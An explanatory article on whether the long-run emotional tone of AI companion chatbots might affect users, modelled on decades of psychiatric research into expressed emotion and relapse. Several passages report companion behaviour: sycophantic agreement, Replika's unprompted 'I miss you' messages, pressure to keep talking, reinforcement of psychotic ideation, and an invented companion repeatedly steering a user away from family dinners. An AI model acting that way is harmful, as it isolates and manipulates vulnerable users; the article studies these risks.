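# Cumulative conversational climate as a risk factor in long-term use of AI companions

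## What is the conversational climate of an AI companion?

An AI companion is a chatbot that someone uses for friendship, romance or emotional support. Some products, such as Replika and Character.AI, are built for this purpose, but many people use general assistants such as ChatGPT in the same way. These relationships can last for months or years. If they do harm, it may come more from the general tone of the conversation over a long time than from any particular reply. Since the 1950s, psychiatric researchers have studied how the emotional tone of a household relates to whether patients relapse after coming home from hospital. Whether the tone of a companion's messages could work in a similar way is an open question.

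### Who uses companions

*The Rise of AI Companions* (Imagining the Digital Future Center, 2026), a national survey from Elon University, found that 27% of American adults who use the internet had used a language model for some social, emotional or personal purpose in the previous six months. These purposes included amusing oneself, so someone who only asked ChatGPT for jokes would count. Only 31% of these users considered their chatbot a friend, which is about one in twelve adult internet users, and 20% had gone to it for company when lonely. Younger people may use companions more. In a Gallup survey of about 16,000 people aged 15 to 22 in 16 countries, 33% had used AI as a companion (Gault, 2026, *Massive New Study Shows How Young People Feel About AI Companions*).

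Most companion use happens on general assistants. In the detailed tables of the Elon survey (Rainie and Husser, 2026), 54% of companion users relied most on ChatGPT, 27% on Google's Gemini and 1% on Character.AI. A definition limited to purpose-built apps would therefore leave out nearly all of these users.

Some research also supports the wider definition. *She's Like a Person but Better* (2025), an interview-style account of relationships with AI companions, traces companionship to features that chatbots share however they are marketed, such as personalised replies and constant availability, and calls the resulting use "fluid". In *How AI Companionship Develops*, Hwang, Li and colleagues (2025) asked 110 people who already had AI companions to talk with a generic chatbot once a week for four weeks. From the third week, participants began to perceive it more like their own companions.

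*The AWARE Framework for Assessing Patients' Use of AI* separates general assistants, structured mental-health agents and companion apps, and warns against assuming that evidence on one category applies to another. The wide definition suits the question, but a trial that used ChatGPT is weak evidence about Replika until someone repeats the trial with Replika.

### Turns, sessions and memory

A turn is one message, from either side. A session is an uninterrupted period in which a user converses with a chatbot, as *Long-term Measurements* (Mitchell, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) defines it. The trajectory is the whole course of a user's conversations over time.

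Sessions tend to be short, so long exposure comes from having many of them. Scientific American's *What Are AI Chatbot Companions Doing to Our Mental Health?* describes an MIT Media Lab survey of 404 regular companion users, 42% of whom logged on a few times a week and 15% every day. More than 90% kept their sessions under an hour. For example, a user who had three sessions a week for six months and received 30 messages in each would receive 2,340 messages from the companion over 78 sessions.

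The software around the model determines what the companion "remembers" of all this. A language model does not by itself retain one conversation when it starts the next. For every reply, the software combines standing instructions, some of the earlier conversation and the user's new message into a text, and the model writes what comes next. Context length is how much earlier conversation the model receives. Within a session, this is often everything so far, up to some limit. For memory across sessions, the software typically saves notes or passages from old conversations and adds them to later texts. *AI as a Therapist, Companion, and Romantic Partner* treats this ability to carry context within and across sessions as part of what makes such systems feel relational. Because of this carried context, the same message from the same user can get a different reply in June than it got in January,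 even though nobody has altered the model.

Elapsed time matters separately from the amount of text. Mitchell and colleagues imagine a user who raises signs of mental health trouble ten times. This may be curiosity about the topic if it happens within one conversation, but may suggest higher risk if it happens over ten weekly sessions with about the same number of words. A model that judges time by the amount of text could not tell the two cases apart.

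### Single-turn evaluation

A single-turn evaluation is a safety test that scores a model's reply to one message with no earlier conversation. A human rater or a model judge (a language model that labels or scores messages in a human's place) marks the reply against a list of criteria. The method costs little and lets testers compare many models on identical prompts.

Scoring individual replies can find problems, because some replies are dangerous on their own and can be recognised without a six-month log. NEI's *Chatbots Reinforce Users’ Psychotic Ideations* describes a study of roughly this type, which Elaine Shen and colleagues published in *JAMA Psychiatry* in March 2026. The study tested three versions of ChatGPT with 79 prompts containing psychotic content. Every version gave inappropriate or only partially appropriate replies at a rate the researchers considered unacceptable in a clinical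 setting, according to Psychiatric News' *ChatGPT Unwittingly Reinforces Users’ Psychotic Ideations*.

Other replies are harder to judge. Suppose a woman tells her companion on Thursday that her sister has invited her to dinner on Saturday, but she is tired and may not go. The companion answers, "You've had such a long week. You don't have to go. Stay in, and we can talk as long as you like." A rater checking for insults, false claims and encouragement of self-harm finds none. The reply is kind and leaves the decision to her. It passes, and probably should, because a good friend might write the same thing.

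Suppose that this woman has had her companion for five months. She has mentioned 22 invitations, and 20 times the companion has suggested that she stay at home and talk to it instead. The Thursday message is the same as before, but a rater who sees only that message cannot know about the other 19 suggestions. The example is invented, and only evidence can show how often real tests miss this kind of harm.

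### A working definition

A working definition of conversational climate is the typical emotional tone and relational behaviour of a companion's messages to one user over weeks or months. Tone means how warm, critical or distressed the messages are. Relational behaviour means how they affect the user's bonds with the companion and with other people. Claire Boine, a law researcher who signed up to Replika to try it, told *Nature*, in an article republished by *Scientific American*, that the app sent her a message saying "I miss you" two minutes after she downloaded it. One such message is merely odd, but if they keep arriving every day for a year, they are part of the climate. Some Replika users wrote on Reddit that messages of this kind made them unhappy, or guilty that they could not give the app enough attention.

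The word "typical" excludes a single terrible message, which is an incident and calls for a different response. The phrase "to one user" is needed because two users of the same app may have quite different companions. In the Elon survey, 28% of companion users had told their chatbot how to treat and respond to them, and 16% had customised its personality.

In a survey by the Imagining the Digital Future Center, users of AI companions complained about too much agreement much more often than unkindness. When asked about downsides, 35% said their chatbot sometimes agreed with them too much, and 27% said it sometimes wanted to keep them talking. By comparison, 6% said it discouraged them from talking with other people, and 4% said it hurt their feelings. These answers rely on users' recollections, and users may not notice a pattern that develops slowly.

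The definition leaves out the user's own messages. Recent work on rating companion transcripts often includes them. For example, *From Reliance to Overreliance* (2026) codes signs such as emotional dependence, where the user seeks comfort from the AI itself, and exclusivity claims, where the user treats the AI as uniquely able to meet their needs, which appeared in 6.9% of transcripts. Such signs are worth recording, but they describe the state of the user. If a climate rating included them, a depressed user's messages would raise the score, which would then "predict" depression that was already there. A rater may still have to read the user's messages to understand a reply. Excluding them from the rating also has a drawback, because the companion responds to what the user writes and the user therefore partly creates the climate.

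Factually wrong advice is outside the definition as well. A companion can gently recommend a dangerous dose of a drug, and a test of factual accuracy is the right way to catch that. The two kinds of problem can overlap, because sycophancy, which means affirming a user's views or actions when agreement is not warranted, often comes with bad advice. If a companion praises a user for stopping prescribed medication, a climate rating would count the unwarranted praise but not the medical error.

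### Three meanings of cumulative harm

"Cumulative harm" from chatbots can mean three different things, and evidence for one is not evidence for the others.

People who describe conversational climate as a risk may mean that the model behaves worse as a conversation grows. Each reply depends on the text the model receives, so a long history of strange talk can make further strange talk more likely. Mitchell and colleagues cite a 2026 study by Nicholls and colleagues as confirmation that accumulated context alone leads models to give delusional replies. Testers can look for this without human users by sending the same final message after a short history and after a long one, then comparing the replies. If context is the whole cause, a fresh session with no stored memory should remove the problem.

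In the case of the dinner invitations, the companion's last reply may be no worse than its first. Any harm comes from messages that are acceptable individually but form a harmful pattern together. Mitchell and colleagues describe something similar, persuasion spread across sessions, which they consider harder to detect than manipulation within one session. To find the pattern, someone has to go through the log and count the invitations the user mentioned and how many of them the companion advised against. The count still needs interpretation, because she may have had good reasons to stay at home.

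Repeated exposure may also change the user, even if the companion's messages stay the same. She may become lonelier, more dependent on the companion, or more certain of a false belief, or she may get better. Analysing the messages cannot establish this. Researchers have to measure the person more than once and include a comparison group, because people's goals and circumstances shift over several months whether or not they talk to a chatbot. Mitchell and colleagues therefore want the field to treat the model as an intervention and measure its effects on people with the tools of behavioural science.

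Conversational climate, the model's behaviour and change in the user can all affect one another. A lonely user writes more, the longer history draws the replies towards her mood, and the replies make it easier for her to turn down the next invitation. But a model may also deteriorate badly over a long conversation without changing the user, who finds it funny and closes the app. Conversational climate describes the pattern in the messages, so it worsens if the model's behaviour worsens over the months. Change in the user is the outcome that the climate might or might not predict, and a study has to measure it separately.

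### The comparison with expressed emotion

The idea that a climate might predict an outcome comes from research on expressed emotion (EE), a rating of how critical, hostile or emotionally overinvolved a relative is towards a patient, based on how the relative speaks about the patient. Emotional overinvolvement covers exaggerated distress, self-sacrifice, overprotection and intrusiveness. *Automatic Detection of Expressed Emotion from Five-Minute Speech Samples* (2022) reports that psychologists and psychiatrists have used EE for more than five decades to identify which adults with mental illness are likely to have the poorest outcomes, at first through long interviews and later through short recordings of a caregiver talking freely. The outcome of most interest here is relapse, the return or marked worsening of symptoms after recovery or stabilisation. EE is attractive as a model because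 it characterises a relationship the patient lives with every day and does not depend on catching one especially harmful remark.

EE is far from an exact fit for companions, because EE raters listen to a relative talking about the patient to somebody else, whereas a companion's log holds messages to the user. Mitchell and colleagues object more generally to using psychological scales on language models, because researchers developed those scales for humans and a model's text only superficially resembles human behaviour. Climate raters can avoid part of that objection if they treat the messages as part of the user's surroundings and make no claim about an attitude behind them.

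Applying expressed emotion to AI companions is therefore still a proposal. As of December 2026, no known study has rated a companion's messages for expressed emotion and then followed the users to see who relapsed. Thomas Pollak, a psychiatrist at King's College London, told Time that clinicians should ask patients with a history of psychosis about their use of AI tools as part of relapse prevention. His advice is about AI use in general, and it would be reasonable even if the tone of the messages had no effect on relapse.

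## What did the expressed-emotion studies measure and find?

Research on expressed emotion began as an attempt to explain why some patients kept returning to hospital. In the 1950s the first antipsychotic drugs allowed British hospitals to discharge many people with schizophrenia. George Brown, at the Medical Research Council's Social Psychiatry Unit in London, worked with Morris Carstairs and others to find out what happened to them. According to *Measuring emotions*, a history of this research (Antić, 2026), the group wanted to know whether living with parents or a spouse helped patients stay well. They found that men who went home to parents or wives did worse than men who went to lodgings or to live with brothers and sisters. Patients whose mothers had jobs outside the house did better than other patients, which suggested that how much time they spent together mattered.

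A family home differs from lodgings in many ways, so the group next looked at the relationships. They saw each man in hospital just before he left, interviewed his relatives at home, and saw them all together soon after his return. More than half of the men deteriorated within a year. Relapse was more common among those whose relatives were highly emotionally involved with them, even after the researchers allowed for how ill each man had been at discharge. The emotion the men themselves expressed was much less closely related to relapse.

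Brown studied what happens to people who already have schizophrenia, and he focused on ordinary family behaviour rather than deeply disturbed relationships. He distanced himself from the theory, held by some psychoanalytic writers of the time, that a certain kind of mother caused the illness. Antić still sees considerable continuity between the two lines of research, because researchers in both judged the emotional life of Western families harshly.

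### The Camberwell Family Interview

The group's work led to the Camberwell Family Interview, which remains the standard way to measure EE. *Measuring Expressed Emotion* (Hooley and Parker, 2006) describes the procedure. An interviewer talks with the patient's key relatives, usually parents or a spouse, around the time of a hospital admission. The patient is not present, parents have separate interviews, and the interviewer records everything. The interview lasts one to two hours and covers how the illness began, what symptoms the relative noticed in the months before the admission, how much tension and irritability there was at home, whether the patient helped with household tasks, and how each family member spends the day.

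A trained rater then scores the recording on five scales: criticism, hostility, emotional overinvolvement, warmth and positive remarks.

Raters measure criticism by counting the relative's critical comments, meaning those that express disapproval, dislike or resentment of something about the patient. They judge tone of voice as well as words, so "He stays in bed until noon" could be neutral or critical depending on how a mother says it.

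Hostility is a rejection of the patient as a person. A rater would call a father critical if he complained that his son never washes up, but hostile if he said of him, as one father in the early research did, "He annoys me just by being there."

The rater scores the interview from 0 to 5 for emotional overinvolvement. As a typical example, Antić quotes a parent who said, "I've sacrificed my life for that child".

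In studies of schizophrenia, a relative counts as high-EE if they make six or more critical comments, make any hostile remark, or score 3 or more on overinvolvement. One such relative makes the household high-EE. The high-EE group can therefore include both a devoted mother who cannot sleep for worry and a father who wants his son out of the house. A relative who makes five critical comments is grouped with one who makes none. The threshold for criticism was also a choice, since Brown's group used seven comments and later researchers lowered it to six.

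Warmth and positive remarks do not affect the classification, partly because warmth was hard to interpret. Very warm relatives were often also overinvolved, so a high warmth score could accompany a good outcome in one family and a bad one in another. Researchers settled on the three scales that predicted relapse more clearly. "Low-EE" means only that a relative did not cross any of the three thresholds, so a low-EE relative may be affectionate or indifferent.

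Raters need 40 to 80 hours of training to code the interview, and each interview then takes two or three hours to code. Knowing the concept does not replace this training. Hooley and Parker cite a study in which psychiatrists who were familiar with EE did no better than chance at identifying which of their patients' relatives were high-EE.

### Shorter measures

In the Five-Minute Speech Sample, which was designed to save time, a relative talks without interruption for five minutes about the patient and how the two of them get along. A trained coder then takes about 20 minutes to score the recording. The coder rates the relative as highly critical for a negative opening statement, a negative description of the relationship, or a single critical comment. Crying, accounts of self-sacrifice and extreme praise count towards overinvolvement. The method has no score for hostility because hostile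 remarks rarely come up in so short a recording, according to *High Expressed Emotion (HEE), Assessed Using the Five-Minute Speech Sample (FMSS)* (Mazza, Formica and colleagues, 2022).

The short version, the speech sample, misses many high-EE relatives. In the original validation study, it identified 15 of the 23 relatives rated high-EE by the full interview. It did better with low-EE relatives, correctly identifying 15 of 17. In a Japanese study, it identified only 4 of 13 high-EE relatives. In another Japanese sample, counting borderline cases as high-EE raised the share of high-EE relatives correctly identified from 54% to 92%, but lowered the share of low-EE relatives correctly identified from 65% to 52%.

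The speech sample is also a weaker predictor of relapse. Several studies of psychosis found no link between relapse and EE as rated from the sample. The clearest positive result came from Israel, where researchers followed 108 patients, most of them with schizophrenia, for nine months after discharge. The odds of readmission were 2.6 times as high for patients with high-EE relatives. But readmission is an imperfect measure of relapse, because a critical or anxious relative may be quicker to take the patient back to hospital.

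In a small study of adolescents with psychotic disorders, neither a speech sample taken at admission nor one taken at discharge predicted relapse, but the two combined did predict relapse over two years. Hooley and Parker take this as a sign that any single sample is a noisy measurement. The same could be true of a single message from an AI companion, though nobody has shown this.

The quickest measure is perceived criticism, for which only the patient rates how critical the relative is, on a ten-point scale. Patients seem to be better judges of this than the relatives are. In Jill Hooley and John Teasdale's study of depressed patients, the spouses' ratings of their own criticism had a correlation of zero with the number of critical comments they made in the full interview. The patients' ratings had a correlation of .27, which is still low. A patient may be responding to something the interview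 does not pick up, or may be more sensitive than others to the same remarks.

### The two London studies

The 1972 study by Brown, Birley and Wing established the link between expressed emotion (EE) and relapse in the form later researchers tested. It followed 101 patients with schizophrenia who went home to live with relatives. Within nine months of discharge, 58% of the 45 patients in high-EE households relapsed, compared with 16% of the 56 in low-EE households.

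Christine Vaughn and Julian Leff repeated the study with 37 patients from hospitals in south-east London and published the results in 1976. Over nine months, 48% of the 21 patients in high-EE households relapsed, compared with one of the 16 (6%) in low-EE households. Two more relapses in the low-EE group would have raised its rate to 19%.

Vaughn and Leff then pooled 128 patients from the two studies and divided them further by whether they regularly took antipsychotic medication and, in high-EE households, by whether they spent more or less than 35 hours a week face to face with the high-EE relative.

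| Household | Weekly face-to-face contact | Regular medication | Relapse within nine months |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low-EE | Any amount | Yes | 12% |
| Low-EE | Any amount | No | 15% |
| High-EE | Under 35 hours | Yes | 15% |
| High-EE | Under 35 hours | No | 42% |
| High-EE | Over 35 hours | Yes | 53% |
| High-EE | Over 35 hours | No | 92% |

In low-EE households, medication made little difference over these nine months. In high-EE households, medication and less contact were each associated with fewer relapses, and patients who had both did about as well as those in low-EE households.

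The striking contrast between 12% and 92% rests on very few people, so the order of the groups is more believable than the exact figures. The pooled sample had 57 patients in high-EE households, an average of about 14 in each of the four high-EE groups. One relapse more or less would change a group's rate by around seven percentage points. For example, 12 relapses among 13 patients would give an observed rate of 92%, but the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 65% to nearly 100%.

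The researchers also didn't assign patients to these groups. People who stop taking their medication may differ from those who continue, and patients partly decide how much time they spend with a relative. Vaughn and Leff found that two-thirds of the patients who had been socially withdrawn or had avoided their families before admission were well at follow-up. Keeping away from a difficult relative may have protected them.

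Contact hours are the closest thing in this research to a dose, and the threshold of 35 hours a week, or five hours a day, is high. Few of the regular companion users in the MIT Media Lab survey are likely to have come close to it, given how short their sessions were. It is unknown whether an hour of messages is comparable to an hour together in person.

### What the pooled studies found

Researchers in many countries repeated the London studies. David Kavanagh reviewed their results in 1992 and found a median relapse rate of 48% in high-EE households and 21% in low-EE households. Bebbington and Kuipers (1994) drew on 25 studies in *The predictive utility of expressed emotion in schizophrenia*.

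Some prominent studies, however, did not find a link between EE and relapse. *Expressed Emotion and Psychiatric Relapse* (Butzlaff and Hooley, 1998) therefore combined 27 studies of schizophrenia in a meta-analysis and found an average correlation of r = .31 between the two. The relationship was strongest among patients with more chronic illness.

Two larger meta-analyses have followed. *Caregiving processes and expressed emotion in psychosis, a cross-cultural, meta-analytic review* (O'Driscoll, Sener and colleagues, 2019) pooled 34 studies with 1,982 patients and found that patients exposed to high EE were 95% more likely to relapse. NeuRA, an Australian research institute, gives this as a relative risk of 1.95 (95% confidence interval 1.65 to 2.30) in its evidence summary, *Technical commentary family relationships*. It rates the evidence as moderate to high quality and the effect as small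 to medium.

*The predictive power of expressed emotion and its components in relapse* (Ma, Chan and colleagues, 2021) pooled 30 studies that followed patients over time, leaving out experiments, in which treatment might have altered the result. Among 1,853 patients, the odds of relapse were 3.74 times as high in households with high expressed emotion as in those with low expressed emotion, with a confidence interval from 2.75 to 5.09.

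### How large is a correlation of .31?

A correlation of .31, a relative risk of 1.95 and an odds ratio of 3.74 express nearly the same finding on three different scales, as a worked example shows.

Suppose 200 patients leave hospital, 100 for high-EE households and 100 for low-EE households, and half of the 200 relapse. When the two groups are equal in size and the overall relapse rate is 50%, the correlation equals the difference between the groups' relapse rates. So r = .31 means a gap of 31 percentage points centred on 50%, with 65.5% of the high-EE group and 34.5% of the low-EE group relapsing.

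The relative risk is the relapse rate in the high-EE group divided by the rate in the low-EE group, 65.5 / 34.5, or about 1.9. The odds ratio is the odds of relapse in the high-EE group (65.5 to 34.5) divided by the odds in the low-EE group (34.5 to 65.5), or about 3.6. Both numbers are close to those in the later meta-analyses. The example is also fairly realistic, since 51% of patients in the studies that Ma and colleagues pooled had high-EE relatives and 44% relapsed.

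Whether this effect is large depends on how it is used. EE accounts for slightly under 10% of the variation in relapse (.31 squared), which seems small, but few hospitals would ignore a difference of 31 relapses per 100 patients. The rating is mediocre at predicting whether one person will relapse. Predicting relapse for every patient in a high-EE household, and for nobody else, would be right about 65% of the time, compared with 50% for a coin toss. About 35 of every 100 patients in low-EE households would still relapse.

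The percentages also depend on how common relapse is. If only 10% of patients relapsed, the same correlation with equal groups would mean relapse rates of about 19% in one group and less than 1% in the other, and the odds ratio would be far higher than 3.6. The patients in these studies had a serious illness and often a recent hospital stay. Most people who use AI companions have neither, so r = .31 cannot be used to estimate how a companion's messages might affect them.

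### Timing and components

Ma and colleagues found that the link weakens with time. The odds ratio was 4.90 in studies that followed patients for up to a year and 2.09 in longer studies. One possible reason is that households change after the interview, so a rating from one interview may be out of date by the second year. In a study in Chandigarh, India, relatives' critical and hostile comments fell sharply between the first interview and the follow-up a year later, which Leff had not seen in British or American families.

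The separate components predict relapse less well than the overall classification does. In the same meta-analysis, more criticism went with more relapse (odds ratio 2.22, from ten studies), and more warmth went with less (odds ratio 0.35, from only two studies with 116 patients between them). Hostility and emotional overinvolvement had no statistically significant relationship with relapse. Excluding two studies with a high risk of bias lowered the odds ratio for criticism to 1.82, with a confidence interval of 0.94 to 3.52, which includes the possibility of no effect.

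Critics had long doubted that criticism, hostility and overinvolvement belonged in a single variable, and *Expressed Emotion in Families* (1987), a review of the early literature, found no good evidence for combining them. The later results give that objection some support. They do not show that overinvolvement is harmless, because fewer studies report it separately and these could easily miss a modest effect. Criticism is the best-supported component to borrow from EE, but most of the research tested the combined category.

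### Selective publication and weak studies

The studies in the meta-analysis by Ma and colleagues had 69 patients on average. Combining small studies can overstate an effect if those with less striking results go unpublished. Ma and colleagues found a slight tendency for smaller studies to report larger effects, which can be a sign that studies are missing. Correcting for it lowered the odds ratio from 3.74 to 3.28, which is still substantial.

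Weintraub, Hall and colleagues (2017), in *Integrity of Literature on Expressed Emotion and Relapse in Patients with Schizophrenia*, used a different check, called a p-curve. A p-value is the probability of getting a result at least as strong as the observed one if there were no real effect, and researchers usually call a result significant when its p-value is below .05. If an effect is real, the significant results should include many very low p-values, such as .001. If researchers tried one analysis after another until one gave a significant result, the p-values should bunch just under .05. Weintraub and colleagues concluded that the EE literature passed the test.

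That reassurance is weaker than it was in 2017. Most papers contain many p-values, and the analyst has to choose which ones to include in the curve. In *The inconsistency of p-curve*, Montoya, Kershaw and Jurgens (2024) reran published p-curve analyses from two other areas of psychology, using every possible selection of the reported p-values. The method did not give reliable estimates or reproducible conclusions. The case against serious publication bias in EE research therefore rests more on the number of independent studies and the stability of the pooled result. When Ma and colleagues removed any one study, the odds ratio stayed between 3.60 and 3.96.

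A more serious weakness is that about three-quarters of the reports in that review did not properly examine other factors that might explain the link, such as how ill the patients were initially. If sicker patients both relapse more and draw more criticism, EE could predict relapse without contributing to it.

### Cut-offs across cultures

Researchers developed the thresholds with English families, and the proportion of high-EE relatives varies widely by place. In a study coordinated by the World Health Organization, over half of Danish families were high-EE, compared with only 23% of relatives in Chandigarh (30% in the city and 8% in the countryside). In one US comparison, 67% of Anglo-American households were high-EE, compared with 41% of Mexican-American households.

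Leff and others explained the low Indian figures by the tolerance of large traditional families. Antić considers that picture romanticised and points out that it omits the violence and oppression that occur in families everywhere. The figures may also partly reflect how expressed emotion was measured. O'Driscoll and colleagues found that research teams had adjusted the scoring of criticism, warmth and overinvolvement to fit local norms, which makes their results hard to compare. For example, a sacrifice that looks excessive to a rater in London may be expected of parents in another country.

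High EE still predicted relapse in most places. Ma and colleagues found no significant difference between Western and Eastern studies in how strongly EE was linked to relapse, although high-EE families were more common in the Western studies (56% versus 41%). Two anthropologically minded critics, Marvin Karno and Janis Jenkins, called EE a "prediction without meaning" because researchers had shown that it correlates with relapse without establishing what criticism or overinvolvement meant to the families. The threshold of six critical comments is therefore a convention that worked for one illness and one interview, and a rating of a companion's messages would need its own thresholds.

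### Depression and bipolar disorder

EE research started with schizophrenia, but Butzlaff and Hooley found that the average link between EE and relapse was significantly stronger for mood disorders and eating disorders. This matters for AI companions because far more of their users are likely to have had depression than schizophrenia.

Hooley and Teasdale asked depressed patients, during their hospital stay, to rate how critical their spouses were of them. Over the next nine months, every patient who gave a rating of 6 or higher relapsed, and nobody who gave a rating below 2 did. The correlation between the ratings and relapse was .64. A tendency for gloomier patients to see more criticism does not seem to explain the finding, since the ratings had almost no relationship with how depressed the patients were at the time. This was a single study, however, and when researchers in Egypt tried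 a simplified form of the question with depressed patients, some of whom had bipolar disorder, they found no association with relapse.

The speech sample has predicted outcomes better in depression than in schizophrenia, although the studies are small. In one study of children with mood disorders, none of the 11 who lived with a high-EE mother had recovered after a year, compared with 8 of the 15 with a low-EE mother. Mazza and colleagues pooled six studies that used the speech sample, with 221 schizophrenia patients and 76 depressed patients, and found an odds ratio of 2.09. This estimate is fragile, dropping to 1.59 when one of the six studies is removed.

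Tong, Dye and colleagues (2026) found only seven studies of bipolar disorder, with 528 participants. These were too few to pool, so their review, *Association Between Expressed Emotion and Relapse of Bipolar Disorder*, describes them individually. High EE was generally associated with more relapse or worse symptoms, and the link was clearer for depressive episodes than for manic ones. In one American study, high EE was associated with more than five times the odds of a depressive recurrence but did not predict mania. In another, it did not predict how soon patients relapsed, but patients with high-EE relatives had more severe depression.

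One study linked overinvolvement to relapse, and another found no significant effect. The study that found the link had 12 patients, and all of its high-EE group and none of its low-EE group relapsed, a result too clean to rely on. Two of the seven studies measured EE and past relapses at the same time, so they cannot show which came first, and years of relapses may well make a family more critical.

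In bipolar disorder, the amount of criticism may also matter less than how much it upsets the patient. Hooley and Parker describe a study of 360 bipolar patients in which the amount of criticism patients reported did not predict their symptoms over the following year. But patients who said criticism upset them a great deal had more severe depressive and manic symptoms a year later, and were well on fewer days.

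## Does a critical or overinvolved household cause relapse or only predict it?

Suppose a mother complains in her interview that her son sleeps all day and never washes, and four months later he is back in hospital. Her criticism may have helped cause his relapse. But he may have slept all day because he was already more ill than other patients, and the illness could then explain both her complaints and his relapse. The criticism and the illness may also have made each other worse, so that he withdrew, she nagged him, and he withdrew further.

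These explanations lead to different predictions. If criticism harms patients, it should predict relapse even among patients who were equally ill at the start, and helping relatives to be less critical should prevent some relapses. If the illness fully explains the link between criticism and relapse, the link should disappear among equally ill patients, criticism should rise and fall with symptoms, and coaching relatives should not help the patient. If criticism and illness feed each other, each should predict later changes in the other, and helping either the patient or the relative should benefit both. The last explanation is the hardest to rule out because it shares predictions with the other two. Research on chatbots has the same difficulty, since people who already feel worse may use them more.

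### Vulnerability and stress

The diathesis-stress (or stress-vulnerability) model is the usual explanation of how a household could cause relapse. A diathesis is a lasting vulnerability to an illness, which may be partly inherited. *Social Functioning Interventions in Psychosis* describes psychotic episodes in this model as the result of an interaction between a patient's vulnerability and the stress in their surroundings. Criticism and intrusiveness at home would be one source of that stress.

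In the simplest form of the model, a person relapses when vulnerability plus stress exceeds a threshold. If the threshold is 10, a man with a vulnerability of 7 stays well in a household that adds 2 points of stress but relapses in one that adds 4. His brother, with a vulnerability of 3, stays well in both. If medication lowers the first man's vulnerability to 5, he also stays well in both. The numbers are invented, but they reproduce the pattern in the two London studies, where medication mattered mainly in high-EE households.

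The model's weakness is that nobody can measure vulnerability directly. If a patient stays well in a harsh household, one can always conclude afterwards that he was not very vulnerable.

Researchers can, however, test some of the steps between a relative's criticism and a patient's relapse. The Camberwell Family Interview takes place without the patient, so the criticism recorded there can only do harm if the relative also expresses it at home. A study by Miklowitz and colleagues, which *Expressed emotion current status* cites, found that relatives who were critical or overinvolved in the interview behaved more critically and intrusively when the family discussed a problem together. There is also some evidence that patients respond physically. In 1979 Nicholas Tarrier and colleagues recorded patients' skin conductance, a sign of arousal, at home. Arousal fell when a low-EE relative joined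 the patient and stayed high when a high-EE relative did. This difference in arousal does not establish that high-EE relatives cause relapse.

### Does the illness come first?

Brown, Birley and Wing considered this possibility in their 1972 study. Among patients with similar levels of disturbed behaviour and work impairment before admission, high EE was still associated with relapse.

In the Northwick Park study of first episodes of schizophrenia (MacMillan and colleagues, 1986), patients from high-EE households relapsed more often, but the difference was no longer significant once the researchers accounted for how long each patient had been ill before admission. A long untreated illness gives a family more time to become exasperated, and it may also make relapse more likely. In Sydney, Gordon Parker and colleagues (1988) found no evidence that patients with high-EE parents relapsed more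 often.

The pooled results show that such failures are exceptions. They cannot show whether the Northwick Park explanation applies elsewhere, because most of the studies Ma and colleagues pooled did not properly adjust for how ill patients were to begin with.

EE also changes over time, partly with the course of the illness. Criticism peaks while the patient's symptoms are most obvious and declines when they subside, according to *Expressed emotion current status*, and EE tends to rise somewhat as the illness becomes chronic. *Schizophrenia in a member of the family* (Lippi, 2016) describes EE falling after the patient leaves hospital, then slowly rising.

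This is what one would expect if illness provokes criticism. The interview also usually takes place around the time of an admission, when many relatives are at their most critical. But a general rise and fall in criticism doesn't explain why relatives differ at the same stage of the illness, and the EE studies relate those differences to relapse.

Norheim, Røssberg and colleagues (2026), in *Expressed emotions and caregiving appraisals among relatives of patients with psychotic disorders*, studied 231 pairs of patients and relatives in Norway. Relatives rated their own criticism and overinvolvement on a questionnaire. The patient's mental health and functioning, the number of years since diagnosis and the relative's own health problems together explained a substantial part of the differences in overinvolvement. The researchers measured everything at one point in time, so they could not tell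 whether a patient's poor health had led to the overinvolvement or followed from it, though it is easy to see why a father would become overinvolved with a son who cannot look after himself.

### Trials that tried to change families

Trials give better evidence about cause because researchers choose at random which families receive help. The groups should then differ only by chance in how ill the patients are at the start.

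Leff, Eberlein-Vries and Sturgeon (1982), in *A Controlled Trial of Social Intervention in the Families of Schizophrenic Patients*, randomised 24 families in which the patient took antipsychotic medication and spent a lot of time with a high-EE relative. Half the families received routine outpatient care. The other half also received education about schizophrenia, a group for relatives, and sessions for the patient and relatives together. According to Leff's later account, *A New Treatment for Schizophrenia*, these additions were meant to solve everyday problems, reduce conflict and help patient and relative achieve some emotional separation.

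Over nine months, 50% of patients in the control group relapsed, compared with 9% in the treated group. The control group's rate is close to what the London studies had found for medicated patients in high-EE households with a lot of contact, and the treated group's rate is close to what they had found for medicated patients in low-EE households. No patient relapsed in the 73% of treated families where the treatment met its aims. Leff and colleagues took the results as evidence that EE helps cause relapse.

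The trial was tiny, though. The 9% relapse rate was one patient in 11, and the 50% rate was six in 12. The reported p-value of .04 matches a one-sided test, which checks only whether treatment helps. A two-sided test on the same numbers gives about .07, which most researchers would not call significant.

Hogarty and colleagues ran a larger trial in Pittsburgh and published the first-year results in 1986. They randomised 103 patients from high-EE households to four conditions, all with medication. In one, the family received education and support. In another, the patient learned social skills, such as how to handle conflict, and the family received nothing extra. A third group had both, and a control group had neither.

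| Treatment in addition to medication | Relapse in the first year |
|---|---|
| None | 41% |
| Family treatment | 19% |
| Social skills training for the patient | 20% |
| Both | 0% |

These rates cover only patients who took part in their assigned treatment, which weakens the protection randomisation gives. The groups were also small. A table in *Research update on the psychosocial treatment of schizophrenia* lists 22 patients in the family group and 23 in the skills group, so one relapse would change either rate by between four and five percentage points.

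No patient relapsed in any household that changed from high-EE to low-EE, just as none had relapsed in the families where Leff's team met its aims. This is weaker evidence than the comparison between randomised groups, because the families that succeeded were not chosen at random. A mother may find it easier to stop criticising a son who is already recovering, in which case his recovery would explain her change.

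The effects also faded at different speeds. After two years, family treatment still had a significant effect on relapse, but the benefit of social skills training had disappeared late in the second year. Combining the treatments no longer gave extra protection. Hogarty thought the effect of family treatment probably weakened too after two years.

Later trials have been less consistent. *Treatment, expressed emotion and relapse in recent onset schizophrenic disorders* (1996) describes a trial with 76 patients who had recently become ill. All received an individual programme, and half also received behavioural family treatment. Only 16% relapsed within a year, and adding the family treatment made no difference. However, parents in both groups had already attended an education programme while the patient was in hospital, so the comparison families had also received some help. *Social Functioning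 Interventions in Psychosis* reviews a Spanish trial by Girón and colleagues in which both groups received individual counselling and one also received family treatment. That group had significantly fewer relapses over two years.

### What the pooled trials found

*The Effect of Family Interventions on Relapse and Rehospitalization in Schizophrenia*, a meta-analysis of 25 trials from 1977 to 1997, found an average effect of r = .20 for family treatment compared with usual care. If half of all patients relapsed, an effect of this size would mean that 40% relapsed with family treatment and 60% without it. Programmes of nine months or more had a larger effect (r = .30) than those of ten weeks or less (r = .14).

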